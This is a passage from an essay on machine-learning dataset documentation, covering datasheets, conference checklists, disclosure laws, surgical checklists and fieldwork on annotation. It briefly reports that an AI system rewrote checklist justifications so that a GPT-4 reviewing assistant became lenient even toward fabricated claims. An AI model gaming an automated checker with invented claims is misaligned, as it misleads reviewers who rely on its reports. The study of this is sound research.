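But inspectors depend on documentation more than this argument implies. Without the figure of 986 prompts in the paper, nobody would have known that 300 was too few. In several cases, the documentation also contained the warning. Phan and colleagues published the five-minute rule themselves, and Maronikolakis and colleagues published the Kenyan kappa.

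UbuntuGuard, a test of safety policies in African languages, reports that its translated Hausa policy documents scored 66.37 on a quality measure, below the minimum of 70 set for the project. The Swahili documents, which went through the same process, scored 93.30. The released collection, presented as covering ten African languages, still includes the Hausa documents. An auditor could have found this by reading past the summary, without opening the data files, but the documentation would have passed under a rubric that gives credit for any discussion of quality.

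### What the files cannot show

The most obvious limit on inspection is access. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, could trace only the 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face whose pages name their training data. For the others, an outsider who relies on the page doesn't know which files to ask for. Commercial developers often keep their data private, and benchmark creators sometimes have good reason to do so. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam hold back a set of questions so that models cannot memorise them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the answers to those questions are any better than the answers to the public ones.

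Inspection also takes expert time. Software can search thousands of datasets for a licence text, but checking 138 programming problems required at least six engineers for each one. Experts may still disagree or lack the necessary knowledge, as they did on some of the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left unsettled. Onuoha and colleagues had only one person rate each slice and did not measure their own reliability, which they acknowledge is awkward because their paper criticises others for the same omission.

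An inspector can also see only what the curators kept. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions that the AI models failed to answer correctly went to reviewers, but the public set contains only 2,500. Nobody can tell from the public set whether the reviewers rejected mostly bad questions or also good ones from fields they did not understand. The fact-checkers behind XTREMESPEECH chose which passages to collect, so the dataset has no record of the posts they saw but left out.

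Finally, the documentation seldom gives reasons for what it includes or leaves out. Longpre and colleagues found no licence for 570 datasets, and readers can't tell whether the authors forgot to choose one or decided against it. A cautious developer has to avoid such a dataset or write to its authors.

XTREMESPEECH provides a clearer example, because its creators did ask the people labelling it why they disagreed. The two Kenyan fact-checkers kept giving different labels to passages about the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two ethnic groups. An inspector comparing the labels could have found the disagreement but might have put it down to carelessness. Maronikolakis and colleagues learned from the fact-checkers that one regarded the groups as ethnic minorities, because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other disagreed, because the groups are among the largest in the country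 and were in power at the time. Both had good reasons, and the form had no suitable category. The team added one, "large ethnic groups", and had the fact-checkers recheck every passage that the change might affect, including those they had agreed on.

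## Does having to document change how datasets are made?

Requiring people to document their datasets can have three effects. It can produce more text, it can help the people who use the data understand what they are getting, and it can improve the curation itself, if a team makes better choices when it knows it will have to explain them. In the street-photograph project, the first effect might be an extra paragraph about labelling. The second might be that a developer reads that the pictures were all taken on dry summer mornings and looks for some taken in the rain. The third might be that a supervisor sends the labellers back to the first 3,000 pictures because he will soon have to state whether anybody rechecked them.

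Box-ticking is the first effect, more text, without the other two. This effect is also the easiest to measure, since a researcher only has to count the text. To measure the third effect, on curation, a researcher would have to compare the data of teams that had to document their work with the data of similar teams that did not. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for datasets, so the evidence on this effect is indirect.

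### A jewellery chain and 171 photographs

The clearest evidence on readers comes from an experiment in Boyd's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers an imaginary job for a jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received the brief and 171 photographs of faces, chosen so that about 89 per cent looked white and 71 per cent looked male.

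Eleven of the engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet that Boyd had written, partly with invented details. It stated that the pictures reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people in them may not have agreed to publication. The engineers worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

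| When the engineer first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one engineer who never raised a problem had a datasheet but did not open it.

The groups are too small for the counts to be strong evidence. If datasheets made no difference and the same 11 people would have spoken up early anyway, a random split would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15 per cent of the time. Boyd's observations of the engineers' screens are more persuasive. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. One engineer joked through most of it, dismissing question after question as irrelevant to the task, until reaching the question about whether anybody had analysed the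 effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". All four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset had a datasheet.

Another engineer was somewhat reassured just because the document existed, reasoning that somebody must already have raised the concerns. That engineer still went on to read it critically, but a busier one might not have.

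The conditions also made it easier for the datasheet to show an effect. Boyd's datasheet was candid about the problems she wanted people to find. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were much in the news. Nearly everybody could name a problem once Boyd asked, which suggests that a blunt question from a colleague might work as well as a long form. Still, the experiment makes it likely that a good datasheet helps some readers notice problems sooner.

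### One detailed datasheet in eleven

Few readers will get a datasheet as frank as Boyd's. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied what 14 practitioners at a large international technology company wrote about their own data. The paper does not name the company, but four of its five authors worked at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed each practitioner, sent them a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions about a dataset from their recent work, and then interviewed them again.

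Only one of the 11 completed forms analysed had detailed answers throughout. The person who filled it in spent five or six hours on the exercise, one or two of them on the datasheet questions and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. Others took between half an hour and three hours. Many answered only the first part of a question. When asked whether and how older versions of the dataset would remain available, several people wrote just "Yes". People who didn't know an answer often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one checked an answer with somebody else.

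The practitioners saw the form as extra work, partly because their jobs didn't reward it. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one data scientist said. Another reason was that the benefit would mostly go to strangers, while the practitioners judged each question by whether they needed the answer themselves. Many also trusted the code that generated a dataset more than any description of it, and expected a separate document to go out of date.

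No single person could have completed the form well, even if they wanted to, because knowledge of the data was also divided. People who received data ready for training often couldn't describe how others had collected it, and the collectors didn't know how others would label it.

Practitioners gave some of their thinnest answers to questions about harm. Five people replied with some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks nobody should use the dataset for. Practitioners wanted to know whether company policy permitted a use but seldom considered whether the use was wise. Few connected the questions to the harm a biased dataset can do until an interviewer prompted them.

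There was also some evidence of reflection. One software engineer called the exercise "thought provoking" and had begun applying the questions to other datasets. The engineer's team already wrote a short datasheet of its own, a practice it started after a valuable dataset turned out to be useless because nobody had documented it. This is the study's closest example of a lasting change in practice, and no rule prompted it.

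Heger and colleagues stress that they were not testing datasheets as Gebru and colleagues designed them. The practitioners got every question at once, after the data had been created, and most of their datasets would never leave the company. Nothing depended on the answers, and people would probably write more if something did.

### Longer answers to a checklist

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist of 15 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Most of the questions concern research in general, but one is about whether any new dataset is well documented. Before the 2024 deadline, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). The assistant compared each answer with the paper and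 marked the answer as fine or as needing improvement. Reviewers never saw the results.

Authors volunteered 234 submissions, some of them repeats of the same paper. The assistant found fault with between eight and 13 of the 15 answers every time. About 70 per cent of the authors who filled in a survey afterwards still called it useful, and a similar share planned changes. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for more details of the set-up.

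In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper, read the feedback and submitted it again. In 39 of them, they rewrote at least one justification, and usually more than six. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In the survey, 35 responses described specific changes, most often more detail in the checklist itself (14) or more information in the paper about experiments, datasets or computing (6). The common themes that Goldberg and colleagues list are all changes to the writing.

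Some of this writing was surely useful. Five authors changed their answer on documentation from "not applicable" to "yes", which helps readers if they then supplied the documents. But the trial's results don't show whether authors gave fuller accounts or padded ones, and the assistant couldn't tell the difference either. When Goldberg and colleagues had an AI system rewrite justifications to win approval, the assistant became much more lenient, even towards fabricated claims. Newer models are much better readers than GPT-4, but a model that sees only a paper and a checklist still can't verify whether the authors did what both describe.

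The timing also limited what authors could do. NeurIPS invited them to take part eight days before abstracts were due, when most of the research was over. The trial is good evidence that feedback on a form makes people write more, but it was very unlikely to detect any other effect.

### What the falling scores can show

The audit by Bhardwaj and colleagues found lower documentation scores for 2023 datasets than for 2021 ones, although NeurIPS had added requirements in between. Ineffective rules are one possible explanation, but there are several others.

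One possible explanation is chance, since the sample has only ten datasets per year. The mix of papers may also have changed as the track grew from 174 accepted papers in 2021 to 322 in 2023. Later years may have included more teams with little experience of publishing datasets, and perhaps more benchmarks assembled from existing material, whose authors have less to report about collection.

The rules and the scores also covered different things. In 2021, NeurIPS already required documentation and a plan for licensing, hosting and maintenance. Later additions concerned common file formats, long-term preservation, metadata and permanent identifiers. These correspond most closely to the four data management elements in the 18-element rubric. If every team had gone from failing all four to passing them, the average score would have risen by 22 percentage points, even with no change in the scores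 for ethics or annotation.

The main problem is that there is no comparison group, and scores might have fallen further without the rules. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* reports that two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no datasheet or checklist for dataset papers. Auditors could score papers from all three conferences over the same years, and a smaller fall at NeurIPS would suggest that its rules had helped. Without such a comparison, the falling scores are only weak evidence that the rules failed, though they don't support the view that the rules worked.

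### Compulsory metadata

In 2025, NeurIPS tightened its rules, requiring authors to host datasets on lasting public sites and supply a Croissant file. The organisers' *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives the aims as a more standard process for authors, more efficient evaluation, and easier access to datasets and comparison between them. These aims mainly benefit readers.

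Readers do seem to have benefited. After the decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers and received 851 and 155 responses.

| Group | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Datasets were easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers | The automatic metadata reports were useful or very useful | 69% |
| Reviewers | The compliance checklist made assessment more efficient | 70% |
| Reviewers | Judged the dataset from the paper alone | 11% |
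| Authors | Hosting went smoothly | 82% |
| Authors | The new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough | 58% |
| Authors | The hosting and metadata rules were effective in improving quality standards | 63% |

About 6 per cent of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the 11 per cent figure is encouraging. If most of the others opened the data, the rule made a little data inspection part of ordinary review, which extra documentation would not have done.

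The authors' judgement of quality is harder to interpret because "quality standards" could mean the standard of hosting, of metadata or of the data itself. The published results don't cover whether anyone collected, cleaned or labelled data differently. The authors also answered after learning the conference's decision, which may have affected their mood.

The 2026 rules come closer to covering curation. Authors must now complete the responsible-AI fields that few of them used when these were optional. In the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, these fields cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, social impact, synthetic data and the sources of a derived dataset. Authors must also list the uses for which they have evidence that the data measures what they claim, and describe the data's history, including the instructions to annotators, quality checks and, where available, agreement between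 annotators. To describe that history properly, the street team would have to explain its rule about café tables.

A submission can be rejected for leaving the fields out, but there is no stated penalty for filling them in badly. The guidelines tell authors that reviewers will check for the information's "presence". Reviewers also see the data, and the NeurIPS call for papers requires a small sample of any dataset larger than four gigabytes so that they can inspect its quality. A determined reviewer could therefore compare the fields with the files, but the guidelines don't require it.

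The announcement also came late for anyone hoping to influence curation. Vanschoren and colleagues published it on 4 May 2026, the day abstracts were due and two days before the deadline for papers. The call for papers also contained the requirement, so some authors may have known about it earlier, but even a month is too short for a team to choose new annotators or photograph another city. A team does have time to use NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool that identifies missing fields and displays a reminder that every dataset reflects choices about its scope and collection.

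Any effect on curation should appear later, among teams that start new datasets knowing what they will have to disclose. Researchers could test for it by relabeling samples from datasets begun before and after the documentation requirement and comparing the error rates, since counting completed fields would measure only compliance.

### Summaries required by law

Legislators have also started to require documentation of the training data behind commercial AI models. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. They must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, the kinds of labels, and the dates of collection. They must also disclose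 whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the data.

One item directly about curation requires developers to state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. A company that had trained a model on the street photographs could satisfy this by writing "We removed blurred and duplicate images to improve quality," without explaining who decided what counted as blurred.

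The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers list large public datasets by name and describe other data in broad categories, such as licensed, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic. For scraped data, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. They report total size only in wide bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a 10,000-fold range.

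The template's section on processing covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how it removed illegal content. It does not require the provider to describe its annotators, their instructions or how often they agreed. The template's main purpose is to help people with legal interests, such as publishers, find out whether a company used their work. It is less useful for learning how the company selected and filtered its data.

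The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Act gave the Commission power to fine companies from August 2026.

Developers that already wanted to reveal more have published more. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, a language model with openly available training data, released a completed EU summary with it. In response to AB 2013, large commercial developers including OpenAI and Anthropic posted general statements about the kinds of sources they used, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. A publisher reading them would learn little about any particular dataset. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California just before the law took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

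Disclosure could still change what goes into datasets through deterrence. A company that has to list the domains it scraped has a reason to avoid sites known for pirated books, whatever its employees think about documentation. But this works only if the summary is specific enough for outsiders to find something to object to, and a "high-level summary" often isn't.

### Answers that no person wrote

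The practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible. Software can already do a good deal of it for machine-readable metadata. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can fill in a Croissant file by reading the paper about a dataset. The test used 602 papers and 30 fields, 20 of which concern responsible AI.

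A model drafted every field. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers then compared the drafts with the text, and at least three of them rated each field. They judged the draft fully correct in 83.4 per cent of ratings. This figure may be slightly too high, since people who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it. It also includes fields that the model correctly left empty.

Arda and colleagues then compared 24 extraction systems. Having one model read the whole paper once worked better than four more elaborate designs that split the job into steps. Systems did worst on the long responsible-AI fields, which required combining remarks from different parts of a paper, and Arda and colleagues call the systems "far from reliable" on these fields. Models stronger than the best one tested have since come out and may have narrowed the gap.

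Some of the difficulty comes from the fields themselves. The volunteers agreed almost perfectly on whether a dataset receives continuous updates, scoring 0.96 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. They scored 0.45 on how the creators had analysed their annotations. If careful people can't agree on what a paper reports about its labels, there is no clear correct answer for a machine to give.

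The main limitation is that software can extract only what somebody wrote, and a better model would not change that. When a paper omits the information for a field, the correct output is a blank. On average, the papers documented 19 of the 30 fields. More than 90 per cent discussed limitations and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter reported when the creators had collected the data or what was missing from it.

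Automation can also hide errors. Auditors sometimes catch a careless team because its form contradicts its paper. If software writes the form from the paper, the two will always match. The street team's paper describes a random sample of streets, so the metadata would too, and an auditor comparing them would find no contradiction.

Software can also score documentation. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes a rubric called DataRubrics, with ten dimensions that include the sources of the data, the guidance for annotators and quality assurance. Its creators scored 100 NeurIPS papers by hand and used language models to score papers from a range of conferences. They complain that existing checks "risk becoming mere procedural formalities", with authors writing vaguely and reviewers lacking the time to probe. A language model that scored papers consistently would save reviewers time, and they present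 it as an aid to reviewers rather than a replacement. But its scores still depend on what authors wrote, so authors could tune their text to it, as Goldberg and colleagues did with the checklist assistant. Conferences could soon have forms written by one model and graded by another, without anyone having thought about the data.

Gebru and colleagues opposed automation for this reason, and Heger and colleagues accept that it conflicts with reflection. The conflict is sharper for some questions than for others. People learn nothing by counting files or copying out a licence, and software makes fewer mistakes, but only the team can explain why it skipped thirty streets. A sensible tool would fill in the facts it can compute from the data and ask people for the reasons, preferably while they still remember them. Arda and colleagues offer their system as a way to produce drafts for authors to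 check. A draft that leaves "collection period" visibly blank might prompt a useful conversation, which a fluent draft with no gaps probably won't do, especially close to a deadline.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Medical researchers have measured what happens when staff have to complete a form, because hospitals can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name.

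*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compares patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) makes the same comparison for 101 hospitals in the province, using the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one.

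| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The death rate nearly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario it fell only slightly, which could easily have been chance. The confidence interval for Ontario runs from a reduction of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to an increase of about 3 per cent. That is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one close to that seen in the eight hospitals.

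Researchers have offered several explanations. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so they had less to gain. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, which miss many complications, while the eight hospitals had trained staff collecting the data. The eight-hospital study also had no comparison group, so part of its improvement may have come from other changes or from people taking more care because researchers were watching.

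The explanation most relevant to datasets is how the checklist was introduced. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local leaders introduced the checklist to their colleagues with training and support from the research team. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals publish how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist most likely failed there because many teams were not really using it. He pointed out that ticking the boxes doesn't prevent complications unless people also do what the items call for.

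Later evidence from South Carolina fits this account. Fourteen hospitals there completed a voluntary programme that helped surgical teams adopt the checklist, and their death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent. The rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly, from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. The hospitals that finished the programme may have been better run, so the checklist may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that a form can change work when people adopt it willingly and have help.

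Unlike most dataset documentation, a surgical checklist is completed early enough to fix the mistakes it reveals. A surgeon who discovers before the first cut that she has the wrong knee can still operate on the correct one, but a street team that discovers in the week of the deadline that it skipped thirty streets can only disclose the omission or keep quiet about it. A closer equivalent to the checklist would be a short meeting before labelling starts, where the supervisor and the labellers work through 20 awkward photographs together and someone raises a difficult case such as café tables.

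A study of surgery also tested directly whether a completed form shows that people did the work. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) had observers watch 142 operations on children. For every operation, the hospital's own data recorded the part of the checklist used before the first cut as complete. The observers saw staff carry out an average of four of its 13 items, and never all 13.

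## What fieldwork on datasets has found

Levy and colleagues' observers could stand in an operating theatre and tick off each checklist item as the staff carried it out. Researchers who study datasets can rarely watch the work this closely, because a dataset team may work for years in several countries and pay another company to do the labelling. They have instead followed a project online, reconstructed one from material its developer left on the internet, joined a laboratory, and visited the firms and training centres that supply annotators. Their findings would matter far more to some users of the data than to others.

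### Rock climbing was not on the list

*Agreements ‘in the wild’* (Engdahl, 2024) studies how a large video dataset of everyday life was made, without naming the dataset. A company and a group of universities announced it in 2021, and computer scientists now use it as a benchmark. Almost a thousand people in countries across the world wore small cameras while they cooked, did carpentry or played board games. The creators described the footage as unscripted and captured "in the wild". Engdahl reprinted the article in his doctoral thesis, *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025).

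He followed the project for 14 months. He interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine-learning practitioners, watched recordings of the team's workshops, and read its forum, its code repository and its instructions to annotators.

The team first had to decide what counted as a daily activity, and it took its categories from an annual American government survey of domestic life. Staff called the result "the list". It did not always suit volunteers in other countries, so the recruiters negotiated with them. Jane, a senior member of the team, asked applicants about their normal routines and suggested that they record the things on the list that they already did. When somebody mentioned an activity that was not on the list, such as rock climbing, she asked for that too. But she did not want hours of cycling, and some of her colleagues set time limits for each activity.

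Tom, who ran the collection in one area, also coached the volunteers in online meetings, where he and his colleagues explained the camera and showed an example of a good recording. One of them then drove to the volunteer's home, helped set up the equipment, and waited in the car until the dinner or board game was over. The team told volunteers to keep tattoos and other identifying details out of the picture where they could. One volunteer later spoke of "performance anxiety".

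Engdahl calls this "alignment work", a term from earlier research on how knowledge passes between groups with different habits. It is unrelated to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. A standard is an explicit rule, such as the list of activities or the required camera resolution. Alignment work is the less visible effort of getting people and equipment to fit the standard by explaining, persuading and making exceptions. In the street-photograph project, the three categories of pavement are a standard, and the supervisor's message about café tables is alignment work. Documentation usually includes the standards but seldom describes the alignment work.

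The labelling needed standards and alignment work too. Workers at two companies in poorer countries described the footage in about four million sentences, which the team estimated at almost 30 years of work. Two people described each five-minute stretch. The guidelines told them to imagine talking to someone who could not see the video, and gave examples such as a person slicing an apple. Their task did not include describing what the person in the video wanted or felt.

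In Engdahl's view, so much preparation undermines the claim that the footage is unscripted. The criticism is fair if "in the wild" means untouched, but computer-vision researchers mostly use the phrase to distinguish ordinary surroundings, with their changing light and clutter, from a studio, and in that sense it was accurate. The team also didn't hide the American survey, which it mentioned repeatedly in project documents. A careful auditor could have found the survey and the annotation guidelines, but probably not Jane's conversations about cycling.

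For many purposes, these findings don't change how someone would use the dataset. A developer who wants software to recognise somebody chopping a tomato needs plenty of clear examples, and coaching probably helped to produce them. The findings matter more to a developer of camera glasses that people will wear all day. Engdahl notes that the footage shows a lot of kitchens but few bedrooms, and little of the time between distinct activities. That developer should test the software on uncoached recordings before relying on a good benchmark score. The hours of footage are also not a reliable guide to how people divide up their day, because the team set limits on the hours.

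He did not test whether the preparation made any model worse. He also followed the project from a distance and heard about much of it afterwards. He was not in the meeting when Jane discussed someone's hobbies, or in the car with Tom, and the team had interviewed the volunteers he quotes. His account of the negotiations therefore depends on what people remembered and chose to tell him. The guidelines and forum posts are firmer evidence because people wrote them for the work itself. He can show that the team negotiated over activities, but not how often this changed what a volunteer recorded.

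### Whose taste trained the filter

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) had no inside access and studied a piece of software that curates data automatically. LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, had gathered 5.86 billion images with captions from the web. To pick out the attractive ones, Schuhmann built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which gives any picture a score. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored 4.5 or more and became the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset. The company Stability AI used this dataset to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

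According to LAION's announcement, the predictor estimates the rating people gave when asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Other people may not like the same images, so Taylor and colleagues investigated which images the predictor scores highly and whose ratings it was trained on.

They answered the first question with an audit. This was not a documentation audit, because they examined the scores that the software gave to real images, which is closer to data inspection. They treated 6.5 as a high score, as many computer-vision researchers do, and began with the captions in LAION's own dataset. For each of a set of words about identity, they calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

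PMI = log (share of high-scoring images whose captions contain the word / share of all images whose captions contain it)

If a word appears in 2 per cent of the captions of high-scoring images and 1 per cent of all captions, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. Equal shares give a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms tested. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people were less likely than average to get a high score.

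They then had the predictor score about 330,000 images of art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 60 Japanese woodblock prints but nothing from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the one that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. In a second collection, mostly of modern Western art, 208 of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city views, reached 6.5, compared with only one of 762 works by Picasso.

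Taylor and colleagues think these results reflect Western and male taste. As they partly acknowledge, some of the pattern probably has more to do with the type of object. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and museums hold a lot of pots and statues. None of the 30,011 images from the Greek and Roman department reached 6.5 either, even though that art is hardly foreign to Western taste.

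For the second question, they used trace ethnography. They read the announcement, the repositories for the predictor and its training data, and an academic paper about one of the training sets. They also watched a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains what he did. The video was unlisted, so it didn't appear in search engines, but they found a link to it in an old message on LAION's public chat server.

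Schuhmann built the predictor on his own. He chose its design because it "worked best just from visual inspection", and he used each of three very different training sets once because that suited his "subjective taste". He said he could no longer find some of his code, and he invited others to improve on the work.

| | Aesthetic Visual Analysis | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
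| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Who rated them | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| What a rating means | How good the picture is for a contest theme | How good it is in general | How good it is in general |
| Documentation | Academic paper | Detailed repository page | One sentence |

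About 60 per cent of the training images came from the photography contests. Members judged those pictures against a theme, such as skyscapes, so they were not answering the question in LAION's announcement. In the other two sets, a typical image had a rating from only one person.

Taylor and colleagues learned this from public documents, without needing access to an office. Close reading of such documents can recover some of what a checklist misses, particularly when the relevant facts are spread over several projects. The page for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions would do well in most audits, and even warns that the raters were largely Western and educated and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". But an auditor who scored each dataset separately would have no reason to connect that warning with the billion images that the predictor later selected.

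The two methods also suit different questions. Taylor and colleagues cite the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who argues that an audit can show that a system is biased but cannot establish how it became so. Their trace ethnography offers a likely explanation, which is that a predictor trained mostly on photographs learned to rate pictures that look like photographs more highly. Proving this would require retraining the predictor without the contest pictures and checking whether Picasso's work was rated any higher. Taylor and colleagues also could not find out why Schuhmann had picked those three training sets, and they warn that traces are no substitute for prolonged observation and interviews.

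People building a generator for abstract art or Islamic calligraphy should not filter the training images with this predictor, and no one should report its scores as a general measure of beauty. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name. The audit alone would justify this advice. The trace ethnography is more useful to someone building a replacement, because it identifies specific practices to change, such as having one person rate most of the images in a set.

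### What stands out in a picture

Florian Jaton, who studies how scientists work, did his fieldwork inside a laboratory. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), he describes following a group of computer scientists as they designed an algorithm for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of an image that attract a viewer's attention.

A published paper in this field usually begins with a problem and then presents an algorithm that solves it. Jaton saw the group spend a long time defining the problem. Its members thought the existing reference datasets were too simple, so they gathered new photographs and paid people online to mark what stood out. The marked photographs became the group's "ground truth", the set of correct answers it used to develop the algorithm and measure how well it worked.

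For this group, a result was correct if it matched the marks those people had made on those photographs. A reader could work that out from a decent description of the dataset, but would find it harder to tell from the finished paper that the group could reasonably have defined the task in another way.

People who only want to crop holiday photographs automatically can ignore this history, but anyone comparing two algorithms should check whether their designers used the same ground truth. If they didn't, the algorithms may be solving different problems under the same name. Engdahl mentions a later study in which Jaton examined a benchmark dataset for cancer immunotherapy and showed that newer research can call into question the assumptions built into it. Medical users therefore have good reason to ask when experts last reviewed the dataset's answers.

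### Asking the client

Much of the labelling for commercial datasets takes place in firms whose workers never meet the people who will use the data. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two such firms in the summer of 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched people at work, sometimes took part, and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at other annotation firms and staff at a computer-vision company in Berlin.

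The fieldworkers had no datasheets to check, because the datasets belonged to the clients. They challenged the common view among researchers that biased labels come mainly from annotators' personal opinions.

In one project, the Sofia firm sorted faces in what looked like private photographs for a company developing facial recognition for phones. The client's instructions fitted into a short email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnicity labels they could choose from were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican".

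The researcher asked Ali, who managed the project, how he could tell whether a woman was over 65. Surprised by the question, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of the annotators had come to him with a difficulty, even though the age groups overlapped, so that a 16-year-old could be either a boy or a man, and the list of categories had no obvious option for people from the Middle East, where almost all the annotators came from. If they had been unsure, they would have asked the client. Eva, the firm's founder, explained, "We usually obey everything that they say."

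The Buenos Aires firm had one project without such instructions. A large company sent it video from a petrol station and asked it to count the vehicles, leaving the team to devise the categories. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They worried about what the client expected, and the employee responsible for quality said they tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer recalled an earlier job on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she had concluded that she must have been wrong all along.

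Clients' categories therefore prevailed over annotators' judgement, but seldom through open conflict. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories that other people then take for granted. The explanation is difficult to test, because annotators' objections to a category and their acceptance of it as obvious can both be read as evidence that it was imposed. Some categories are simply obvious. The Sofia firm also marked damage on photographs of cars, and few people would disagree about which part is the door. Many of the annotators in Sofia also spoke limited English, and the interviewer had to simplify her questions, so "It's easy" may have been all that Ali could comfortably say.

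The evidence about procedure is stronger. At both firms, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior instead of discussing them with one another, and the client made the final decision. The firms kept hardly any record of who had decided what. In Sofia, annotators often didn't know what the labels were for.

This should change how a user reads an agreement score. When annotators in Sofia labelled images inconsistently, Ali summoned them to the office for an "alignment meeting" so that they would all interpret the images the same way. If a firm measures agreement after such a meeting, a high kappa shows that annotators have learned the client's rule, which may still be a bad one. That hardly matters for the car doors, but a user of the face labels should treat "Indian" as a record of what annotators in Sofia thought an Indian person looked like, and should not use it to check whether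 a system works equally well for people who are Indian.

Much of this would be clear if the client published its email. Miceli and colleagues want clients to keep a record of their instructions, and propose adding questions to the documentation, such as who devised the categories and who settled disagreements. But a client may refuse to answer them. The researchers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company that ordered the car labels asked them not to publish the details.

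### An American profile

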